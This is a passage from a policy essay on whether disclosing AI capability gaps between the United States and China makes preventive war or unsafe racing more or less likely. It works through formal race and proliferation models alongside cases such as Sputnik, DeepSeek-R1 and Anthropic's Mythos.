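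On this account, being able to see a rival's weapons programme prevents war by deterring the rival from starting one. The effect is less clear once a programme is known to be under way. Bas and Coe (2012) argue in *Arms Diffusion and War* that, in the nuclear cases they study, states knew that a rival was trying to build a bomb but were uncertain about its progress. President Truman knew in 1946 that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb but did not attack. Bas and Coe suggest that this was partly because American officials expected the work to take much longer than it did; the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. If Bas and Coe are right, the American overestimate helped to keep the peace, and better information might have endangered it.

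Their later model makes the point more exactly. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, divide a weapons programme into two stages. In each period the rival finishes the first stage with probability ε, and once there it finishes the second, and has the weapon, with probability λ. The watching state notices a finished weapon at once. Otherwise it learns which stage the rival has reached only now and then. After *i* periods without news, it should believe that the rival has entered the second stage with probability

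P = S / (1 + S), where S = ε(α + α² + … + αⁱ) and α = (1 − λ) / (1 − ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2 and λ is 0.1. P is 18% after one silent period, 59% after five, and 80% after ten. The watcher has seen nothing alarming, yet its suspicion has grown until an attack may look better than more waiting. A single reliable report that the rival is still in the first stage resets P to zero. Such a report calms the watcher without anybody giving up a weapon, which is the clearest form of the arms-control argument.

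In the model, however, the watcher attacks immediately if the report shows that the rival is in the second stage. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring makes the watcher more patient when there is no news, and makes "mistaken" wars, fought against programmes still in their first stage, less likely. But it does not generally make war less likely overall. When monitoring starts out poor and the watcher is impatient, better monitoring may reduce the risk of war while giving the rival more chances to finish. In most other conditions it raises the risk of war, because the watcher more often catches the rival close to success.

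The historical record is thin but fits the emphasis on progress. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises what Bas and Coe found in 219 cases. An attack followed in about 6% of cases where intelligence put a nuclear programme less than four years from success, and in 1.9% where success seemed further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to consider an attack seriously when success seemed near. At those rates the data contain at most about thirteen attacks, too few to support fine distinctions. Bas and Coe also had only American estimates, so they had to assume that other potential attackers, such as Israel, had similar ones.

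The two theories lead to different advice because they start at different moments. Debs and Monteiro ask how openness affects a state that has not yet decided to arm, whereas Bas and Coe assume that the state will always keep trying to arm. Competition in AI looks more like the second case. The United States and China are both investing openly, and neither could plausibly deter the other by threatening war. But the nuclear model depends on an agreed event that counts as success, and AI has no equivalent to a working bomb. An official worried about AI has to choose a threshold, perhaps a system that can disable an enemy's missiles or one that can improve itself without human help. To make a preventive attack less likely, a disclosure would therefore have to show how far a model is from the particular ability the other side fears, which a general score does not show.

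### Would faster progress bring clarity?

Sarah Kreps, whose call for openness the first section described, takes the argument from uncertainty further than most arms controllers would. In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, she defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell who is close. The longer that period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. So it might be safer to get through it quickly, provided that the main governments and firms can watch each other's progress.

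She also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and if different countries' simulation platforms followed common protocols, their leaders might at least start from similar forecasts. She considers a single system under the United Nations implausible. As evidence that uncertainty can lead to crises, she cites those in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other.

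The last of those crises, the Cuban missile crisis, gives her argument little support. By October 1962 the Americans had known for a year that they were far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev had always known it. But Washington had not known that he would try to change the balance by placing missiles in Cuba. A country can have a good count of its rival's weapons and still be uncertain about its intentions.

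Kreps also links speed with visibility, though a race can be fast without being visible. In her argument, rivals become calmer when they can see each other's capabilities, and speed only makes that happen sooner. A fast race run in secret would give each side less time to correct larger mistakes. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks that speed also discourages care. He notes that companies which once held back a finished model for many months now typically describe outside testing that lasts between a few days and a few weeks. He also expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the period of uncertainty will be short whatever anyone does, and there is little to gain from hurrying through it.

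Measurement is a harder problem for Kreps, who admits that AI has no equivalent of a missile count. She wants governments to see test results and training scale, and would add electricity use. Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI can be measured so neatly, and warn that both sides in a confrontation might expect to win. In 1961 a launcher meant much the same thing to American and Russian analysts. When respected AI rankings differ as widely on China's lag as they did in late 2026, each government can believe the one that suits its fears or hopes.

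Disclosure can still help when capabilities are poorly measured, if it shows how uncertain the estimates are. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that certainty about an opponent's strength is calming when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders often claim more precision than they have, which can make war more likely. He finds that this happens most when the officials who run a country's diplomacy have no part in the estimates, or when its leaders have never seen combat. Giving Beijing a single number for the American lead could do harm by encouraging this false precision. A range with the reasons for it would probably be safer, especially if diplomats as well as intelligence officers helped to interpret it.

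### Which fears about AI information can relieve

The closest AI equivalent of the missile gap is the fear that a rival is hiding a lead. If one government wrongly suspects the other of hiding much stronger models, learning the truth would remove a reason for extra spending. But neither government can rule out hidden models with satellite photographs, the way the United States used Corona's to rule out a large Soviet missile force. Each would need evidence of the most the other could have built, such as an account of its computing power, and would have to trust that the account was complete.

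If self-improving AI carried one country far ahead within months, a truthful report in March might offer little reassurance by September. The model of nuclear programmes gives a rough idea of the effect. If the chance of finishing the first stage in each period doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, one silent period raises the watcher's suspicion to 38% instead of 18%. Faster progress would require more frequent reports, and a missed one would be alarming. Governments would do better to agree on a schedule before anybody thinks a sudden jump has begun, because a developer in the middle of one would have strong reason to stay quiet.

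An accident is easier to deal with, because a government can admit a malfunction without revealing how strong the system is. The admission helps only if the damaged country believes it, and a real attacker would also claim a malfunction. But the government can support its claim by stopping the damage and helping with repairs, which an attacker would be reluctant to do.

Disclosure cannot remove the fear of a lead that is real, visible and growing, because the weaker side has not misjudged anything. Bas and Coe trace preventive war to states' inability to make binding promises not to exploit new weapons once they have them, and knowing exactly how strong a rival will be does not solve that problem. Regular reports might help the weaker side time an attack better, or even persuade it that time was running out.

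Evidence that it would survive being behind could reassure such a state. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would be unlikely to give a country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces, because the opponent could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its command systems off networks, and because nobody could rehearse the attack. A government that accepted this could fall far behind in AI without expecting to be conquered. Rendall and colleagues add that a state that did not accept it might be quick to fire in a crisis, even if its worry were unfounded. To settle that worry, Chinese or American generals would need to know how well their own submarines and mobile launchers could hide, and reports on the other side's AI models would not contain that information.

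## When knowing the gap makes the race more dangerous

A government that overestimates its rival may build too many weapons. In a race for a new technology, it can also skip the precautions that keep the technology from harming everyone. Accurate information about the rival sometimes makes this second problem worse. A country can be careful if it knows it is far ahead, but it may feel that it can't if it knows its rival is close behind.

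*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea as teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model to rival states and added luck as a factor.

### How the race works

Two competing states each start with a capability x, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner deploys the technology, which goes well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

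A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 1 − η if its rival wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, η, is how much a state loses when its rival wins safely. At η = 0 a state does not care who wins, and at η = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Taking full precautions always lowers performance by one unit. If μ is 3, that is a third of the largest possible lead. If μ is 0.5, a state that skips every precaution will beat any rival that takes them all. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, interprets μ as the difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

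In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the better performer does not always win. If the two performances are kᵢ and kⱼ, state *i* wins with probability

Pr(i wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)))

where *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, which is what Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

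Both papers compare outcomes under different levels of information. With no information, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. With private information, each knows its own capability but not its rival's. With public information, each knows both.

### What each state does when the better performer always wins

A state that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε is more likely to win, but its victory is more dangerous. With no information, both states reason alike and choose the same safety level s. Cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its payoff by ηs, from (1 − η)s to s. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because the state wins half the time and its victories are now riskier by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2η), so both states choose that level, or s = 1 if μ/(2η) is greater than 1.

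This is the safest case. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in AI in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. No disclosure policy could bring it back, because Washington would still know what American firms can do even if it kept that information from Beijing. The useful comparison is therefore between private and public information.

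With private information, a strong state expects to win anyway and can be careful, while a weak state is tempted to gamble. Suppose each state chooses s = ax for some constant a. Its performance is then (1 − a)x, and it beats every weaker rival, which happens with probability x/μ. Cutting ε takes it past rivals slightly stronger than itself and raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − a)μ). Each of those wins is worth ηax, and the cost is ε times x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives a = 1/(1 + η), so

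s = min(1, x/(η + 1))

The stronger state always wins, and the larger of two random capabilities has density 2x/μ². Averaging 1 − s over that density gives the risk of disaster:

private risk = (1 + η)² / (3μ²) if μ ≥ 1 + η, and 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) otherwise

With public information, only the gap Δ between the two capabilities matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The laggard starts Δ behind, so to overtake it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it would then win a prize worth s − Δ. If it accepts defeat it gets (1 − η)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/η, and a leader who wants to stay ahead chooses

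s = min(1, Δ/η)

With enmity of 0.9, a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses safety of only 0.11 and runs an 89% risk of disaster. A leader who is at least 0.9 ahead takes every precaution. The gap between two random capabilities has density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², which gives, for μ ≥ η,

public risk = η/μ − η²/(3μ²)

The table applies these formulas to several combinations of enmity and μ.

| Enmity η | Range of capability μ | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
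|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 1.44 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

Between bitter enemies with a wide range of possible capabilities, making capabilities public doubles the risk. Between milder rivals with a narrower range, it reduces the risk by more than a quarter. The dividing line comes from setting the two formulas against each other. If μ is at least 1 + η, public information is more dangerous when

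μ > ((1 + η)² + η²) / (3η)

The article by Emery-Xu and colleagues prints a cube where this formula has a square. The cube is probably a slip, since the article's own strategies give the square. At η = 0.9, the printed version puts the threshold at 2.84 and implies that public information is safer at μ = 2, but the table shows it is riskier there. At η = 0.3, the corrected threshold is about 1.98. Above an enmity of about 0.62, the threshold falls outside the range where the formula applies, so the crossing has to be found from the other private-risk formula. At η = 0.9, that crossing is at about 1.44.

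Armstrong and colleagues explain why secrecy does better as μ grows. Under private information, disaster is possible only if the winner is weak, so both states must be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². Under public information, the two states only have to be close in capability, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ. At enmity 0.9, doubling μ from 3 to 6 cuts the private risk to a quarter but only about halves the public risk.

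### When luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated the race at μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9 for different levels of decisiveness (*m*). Public information made the race safer when *m* was below 6 and riskier when *m* was above 6.

The threshold of 6 deserves little weight outside that simulation. At those values of μ and η, public and private risk are almost identical when the better performer always wins, at about 0.49 each. The extra danger of openness that appears above 6 must therefore fade as *m* keeps rising. With μ = 3 it would not fade, because public risk approaches twice private risk.

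It is easier to trust the underlying idea that cutting corners gains a state little, even against an equal, if luck decides much of the race. At an exact tie, setting the gain from a small cut in safety equal to its cost gives a safety level of s = 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1, where η is enmity and *m* is higher when luck matters less. Two equal states with enmity of 0.9 take every precaution while *m* is below about 2.2, but choose a safety level of 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.11 when it is 20.

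The atomic bomb illustrates how decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily on the project. They ran the first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development and that secrecy is safer near the end. But the United States was also at war by 1942, so its enmity had risen along with its certainty, and this example cannot separate their effects.

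### Which news calms and which endangers

These risks are averages over many possible races, whereas a real disclosure reveals one gap. The formulas show what it does. If the leader's capability x is below 1 + η, revealing the gap makes it more careful only when

Δ > ηx / (1 + η)

For disclosure to make the leader more cautious, the gap has to exceed about 47% of the leader's capability when enmity is 0.9, but only 23% when enmity is 0.3. If the leader's capability is above 1 plus the enmity level, the leader was already taking every precaution, and disclosure can only make things worse.

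Learning the capability gap makes a race more dangerous when two states are nearly tied and safer when the gap is wide. With μ at 3 and enmity at 0.9, two strong states with capabilities of 2.9 and 2.8 both feel secure and choose full safety if neither knows the other's capability. Once they learn how close they are, the leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.11. If the capabilities are instead 1.5 and 0.3, a leader that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety of 0.79 because it fears the rival may be stronger. Once it learns the rival's capability, it raises its safety to 1.

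Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a historical case for each combination of gap and secrecy. The missile gap is their example of a large gap that secrecy made dangerous, and the space race after Sputnik is their example of a small, visible gap. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case of a large, visible gap. States that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have mostly accepted limits and inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Argentina and Brazil had the skill to build a bomb but didn't think a race was worth the risk. North Korea thought it was, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to greater enmity.

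Their example of a small, secret gap is South Africa, which worked on nuclear weapons from 1971 and put secrecy before speed. It refused international inspection of its reactors, and the United States grew suspicious and stopped selling it nuclear fuel. South Africa still assembled and stored its first weapon in 1979, built five more by 1990, and then dismantled them all. Because nobody knew how far it had got, no rival hurried to match it and foreign governments responded only moderately.

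None of these cases tests the model very closely. South Africa was hiding from the United States and the Soviet Union, which had been nuclear powers for decades, so it doesn't seem to have been in a close race with anyone. Non-nuclear states have many reasons besides a wide gap not to build the bomb, including alliances and the threat of sanctions. The missile gap made the United States build more missiles, but in the model, states can change only how careful they are.

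### The case for a truce between equals

Even if a near tie is dangerous, it may also be the best time to stop racing. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) ask the reader to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run. Two runners on the starting line would do better to call the race off. Responding to the panic in Washington over DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, the United States should race less.

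The model supports half of this. With enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's expected payoff from racing is 0.11 and the laggard's is about 0.01. If both agreed to take every precaution and let the stronger state win, the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.1. At a gap of 0.8, the same agreement would raise the leader's payoff by only about 0.11, because the race is already fairly safe.

But the temptation to break the pact is also greatest when the race is close. With a gap of 0.1, the laggard can cut its safety by slightly more than 0.1, win, and raise its expected payoff from 0.1 to about 0.9. With a gap of 0.8, cheating would get it only about 0.2. An agreement between near-equals therefore depends on each being able to check the other's precautions. Knowing the rival's capability doesn't help with that, and capability is the only thing anyone discloses in either race model.

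Goldstein and Salib anticipate the objection that AI has no finishing line, so a longer lead brings a bigger prize. They answer that each extra step ahead is then worth more than the last, so the first steps away from a tie are worth the least. Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for the chance of winning implies the opposite. A small gain in performance raises that chance by *m*/4 per unit at a tie, but by only 0.09*m* per unit for a state that already has a 90% chance. Whether two equal rivals should feel desperate or relaxed therefore depends on whether AI has a threshold that one of them can cross first. If officials believe that a self-improving system would settle everything, the formula probably describes their incentives better.

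Goldstein and Salib suggest that the two countries run a joint laboratory, with enough openness about other leading laboratories to show that the joint one is still the best. In a looser bargain, the leader would share some discoveries in return for the laggard's promise not to pursue a particular technology. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) finds that when the rewards of winning are high, a self-enforcing pact of this kind prevents a race only if the gap is medium-sized. This is a problem for the footrace argument because near ties are among the cases where the pact fails.

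### Laggards who gamble

In the limit that Armstrong and colleagues studied, a laggard never wins, so it never causes a disaster and only frightens the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a laggard that can gamble.

In the model, the race runs over many periods. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. The danger disappears at the top level of knowledge, so states have a reason to wait. A state's payoff is 0 if it avoids both defeat and disaster, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if it is defeated, where *e* stands for enmity.

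Here a tie can be safer than a gap. Stafford and colleagues compare the race with three runners near the finish. One who is neck and neck with a rival won't cheat if there is a good chance of getting caught, and one who is hopelessly behind gives up. The runner who cheats is slightly too far back to win honestly. In their model, a laggard takes the gamble when enmity is high and its weaker technology has a decent chance of success. More exactly, for suitable values of the other quantities, a gap is riskier than a tie if

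e × p > τ

where p is the chance that a laggard's attempt to deploy ends the race, by victory or disaster, and τ is a threshold that depends on the risks of deploying. If the product of *e* and p is a little below τ, a tie is riskier. If it is lower still, both states wait until the technology is safe.

An experiment with human players suggests the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Participants who fell behind were more inclined to take the unsafe option. Players in a laboratory aren't responsible for a country's security or for a real disaster, so the result shows only that the impulse exists.

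A wide gap reassures the leader in one model but may provoke the laggard in the other. In both, a hopelessly wide gap is safe and enmity never makes a race safer. Their results differ for a medium gap between hostile states, and many American officials would describe AI in roughly those terms. If the laggard can deploy something dangerous on its own, proof that it is behind may do harm even as it allows the leader to relax.

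### What the models leave out

The race models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu last one round, so neither state can see and respond to the other's moves. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop, and suggest the model may also fit the United States and China. Each advance raises the chance of a disaster that ruins both. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and follow. If the news travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes self-sustaining and disaster is certain.

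In their model, the helpful information is whether the other side has stopped, which is a fact about conduct. Even this can backfire if each firm suspects that the other might never stop. Faster news then reduces the downside of waiting for proof before stopping, and an agreement that would have worked at once can fail. If news gets faster still, the agreement works again. With very little trust, every outcome ends in disaster.

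When asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so". Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives one reason. In its model, competitors see a firm's new abilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more it gains by breaking a deal to slow down. A private head start such as the one Anthropic had with Mythos would therefore make a deal harder to keep.

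Capability is also fixed in the one-round models. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that such races are usually too short for a state to expand its budget much, but the US–China competition has already gone on for years. In these models, a state can't spend more when it learns it is behind or less when it learns it is safely ahead. The models therefore can't show whether better information leads to smaller build-ups, which is the arms controllers' main claim. They also assume that the laggard learns nothing useful from the disclosure. In reality, seeing that something works may help it catch up, which would narrow the gap and change the leader's incentives again.

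In these models, accidents are the only danger, so a laggard never attacks out of fear. This omission matters most for the reassuring result that news of a wide and growing gap makes the leader more careful. In the nuclear cases in the previous section, governments considered force when they learned that a rival was close to success. Disclosing such a gap could therefore make American laboratories safer but also make American data centres more likely to be attacked.

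Both papers also assume that nobody would prefer a disaster to a rival's win. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival, which suggests enmity near the top of the scale. They add that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, whereas in the models every state knows exactly how risky its choices are.

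Finally, the models compare races in which both states know each other's capabilities with races in which neither does. They don't cover races in which one side reveals its capability and the other stays silent, even though Beijing learned about Mythos that way. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying for later work.

### Where the United States and China would fall

The race model measures the American lead against the performance a state would give up by taking full precautions. Both can be roughly converted to time. If the leader is L months ahead and full precautions would delay it by T months, its safety is L/(ηT), or 1 if that is smaller, where η is enmity. Suppose T is 12 months and enmity is 0.9. A three-month lead then gives a 72% risk of disaster, and a nine-month lead gives 17%. If enmity is 0.3, a three-month lead gives 17%, and a nine-month lead removes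 the risk. The model assumes that disaster is certain when a state takes no precautions, so these percentages are useful only for comparison. Still, published estimates of China's lag range from about three months to nine, which is most of the difference between an alarming race and a fairly safe one.

Nobody has a good figure for T, which would have to include the time needed to test a model, secure its weights and fix the problems found in testing. Laboratories disagree about how much of this is necessary. The two governments might therefore learn more from discussing how long each side's precautions take than from another benchmark score.

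Decisiveness is at least as uncertain, and officials' beliefs about it matter more than the truth because they choose their precautions based on those beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one by known methods, which fits the training of ever larger models. But leads in AI can be short, as part of Mythos's was, and winning a round is not worth a disaster if the lead soon disappears. Disclosing proof that AI systems were speeding up their own development would raise estimates of decisiveness, but it might also show that the gap was small.

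Estimates of enmity come mostly from speeches, which politicians often write for voters at home. The kind of reassurance about nuclear forces described in the previous section would probably reduce enmity. Stafford and colleagues would also ask whether the best systems available to China, the laggard, are already good enough to be worth a reckless gamble. The cyber tests described earlier matter more to that question than the general rankings do.

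The gap with China may not be the one that determines how cautious American companies are. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's caution depends only on its lead over the second-place team, and every extra team raises the risk. Since 2023 the company in second place has often been American. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI surely don't regard one another's success as a catastrophe, so enmity between them is lower, but the gaps between them are also smaller. A confidential report that reassured Washington about Beijing would do little to slow a company that was worried about an American competitor.

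## Whether announced progress helps the other side catch up

Unlike the laggards in the race models, a real country that is behind learns from what its rival reveals, in three ways. Once the rival shows that something is possible, the lagging country's engineers know which direction will work and its ministers have a reason to fund it. Knowing how the rival did it lets the country avoid repeating the rival's failures. Access to the system itself can save it most of the work.

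A rival gets access to an AI model either by downloading open weights or by distillation. Distillation copies only the model's behaviour, while its weights, design and training data stay hidden (Daily Maverick, *Crossed Wires*, 2026). In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, but acknowledged that the copies fall short of the originals. That summer, China's Commerce Ministry rejected a similar charge against Moonshot AI. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

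A competitor with ordinary paid access to a model can also learn something about method by watching it solve problems. The Chinese outlet Founder Park made this point after the Mythos announcement, in an article that ChinaTalk translated. It argued that once a company stops selling its best model, trailing laboratories can no longer distil it and will find it harder even to learn how it works.

| What a company or state reveals | Shows that it can be done | Shows how | Gives access |
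|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that a model exists and what it can do | Yes | Hardly at all | No |
| Test results or a system card | Yes, in more detail | A little | No |
| A technical report on training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paid use of the model | Yes | A little, from watching it work | In part, through distillation |
| Open weights | Yes | In part | Yes |

Companies routinely reveal what is in the lower rows for commercial reasons, while a message between governments would normally include only what is in the first two. A government worried about helping its rival catch up should therefore worry more about what its firms publish and sell than about what its diplomats say.

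### Sputnik and AlphaGo

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite, Explorer 1, on an Army rocket 119 days later, on 31 January 1958. The United States caught up this quickly even though Sputnik taught its engineers almost nothing about building rockets. The country had announced in 1955 that it would launch a satellite, and by 1956 an Army team under Wernher von Braun had a rocket that could probably have done it with small changes. The government had given the job to a Navy project instead. After Sputnik, it told the Army to prepare a launch too, and in December the Navy's rocket exploded on its launch pad.

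Without Sputnik, an American satellite would probably still have gone up in 1958, since the Navy launched one that March. Sputnik's larger effect was political. Gazeta's *China declara guerra pela inteligência artificial. E o Brasil com isso?*, a Brazilian newspaper column, credits the shock with creating NASA, heavy subsidies for math and science teaching, and the space race that put Neil Armstrong on the Moon twelve years after the launch. Some of this would have happened anyway, but surely more slowly and with less money.

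The column describes a similar reaction in China. According to the column, 280 million Chinese watched on television in 2016 as AlphaGo, a program from a Google-owned company, beat a world champion at the board game Go. It describes this as China's "Sputnik moment" in AI and the start of an accelerated push for world leadership. The timing fits, since the Chinese government published a plan the following year to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But the column gives no evidence that the match caused the plan, and ministries probably had other reasons to begin work on a document of that size.

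The plan in turn alarmed Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. Technology companies cited China when arguing against regulation, and defence contractors cited it when seeking work. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Neither the game of Go nor the plan revealed any useful technique, but each seems to have helped AI enthusiasts on the other side get funding.

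### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company said that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and with more time spent reasoning. It did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, which made distillation harder. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview.

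By announcing o1, OpenAI showed DeepSeek that a reasoning model was possible and gave it a direction to pursue, which may have helped considerably. But in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1, so it would probably have built a reasoning model anyway. It could not have known so early that the same approach would keep improving results with more computing power. Learning this from OpenAI might have saved it some months, though nobody outside DeepSeek can say how many. Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, could also explain part of the speed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of distillation, although neither company offers its models in China. If they are right, OpenAI helped DeepSeek more by selling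 access to its models than by announcing o1.

With R1, information then flowed the other way. DeepSeek released the weights, described the training in a paper and chose a licence that lets anyone train other models on R1's answers, so it opened all three routes to its competitors at once. When the news reached the American public a week later, the investor Marc Andreessen spoke of "AI's Sputnik moment". Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value in a day because investors feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. Neither side of the disclosure argument would have predicted that investors would first respond to a rival's success by betting on less building.

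Washington's response looked more like a race. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, presents the ban as one step in a campaign of controls that began in October 2022, so it might well have come without R1. R1 showed that Chinese firms could build advanced models despite the controls. Some Americans took that as a reason to abandon the controls, but Anthropic told the White House in March that they should stay strict.

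Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a study of Chinese AI policy, finds that DeepSeek's R1 also accelerated AI adoption in China, while raising doubts about whether the country's AI strategy is worthwhile. A company that reveals a success attracts customers and political favour at home, and that boost could be larger than any help the announcement gives foreign rivals.

### What followed Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest recent test of what an announcement does by itself, because Anthropic described the model's strength in detail, said little about how it was built and gave China no access. One Chinese commentator, in ChinaTalk's digest, said the company was telling people exactly how strong its best model was while refusing to let them use it. Thorbecke writes in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that some in China saw a "reverse DeepSeek" moment, a reminder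 that American firms were still ahead.

Chinese companies soon promised to catch up. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reported that Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would match Anthropic's best model before the end of the year. That month, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap in self-improving AI after Anthropic said Mythos was edging towards it. By the end of June, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported that a Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities. But spotting a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos at building working attacks.

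The dates suggest that the announcement caused little of this progress. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, 17 days after Mythos, which is too little time to train a flagship model. GLM-5.2 came ten weeks after Mythos and Kimi K3 came 100 days after. Their makers could have added some training on cyber tasks in that time, but they had probably settled the size of the models and the supply of chips earlier. A response that arrives within four months has to rest on work the rival had already begun, so it doesn't prove that an announcement speeds up a rival. Explorer 1 and R1 fit the same pattern. Any effect of Mythos on Chinese budgets would show in the models of 2027, much as the full effect of Sputnik showed in the 1960s.

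If announced progress helps the other side catch up, the effect most likely begins with more money for its developers. In June the Shanghai Stock Exchange made it easier for developers of large AI models to sell shares before they make a profit. Shen and Baptista's *China to support IPOs by 'future industry' startups, large model companies* attributes the change to rivalry with the United States and notes that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing share sales. This is the clearest example of new support for Chinese developers in those months, but nothing ties it to Anthropic's Mythos model. The article does not mention Mythos, and the exchange was also helping makers of rockets and chips.

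Some of the anger in China concerned access. In June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign entity, and the company temporarily switched both models off. Z.ai quickly launched its new model as open source, and its shares jumped. Tang called the American restriction "deeply regrettable" and set the launch for 5:21, apparently a jab at the order, which Anthropic said it received at 5:21 p.m. Chinese companies had lost little, since Anthropic had already blocked firms under Chinese control in 2025, but Z.ai could now tell customers everywhere that American models might be withdrawn without notice. Announcing a model without offering access gives a rival a reason to build its own version, and a public ban also gives the rival an argument to use with customers.

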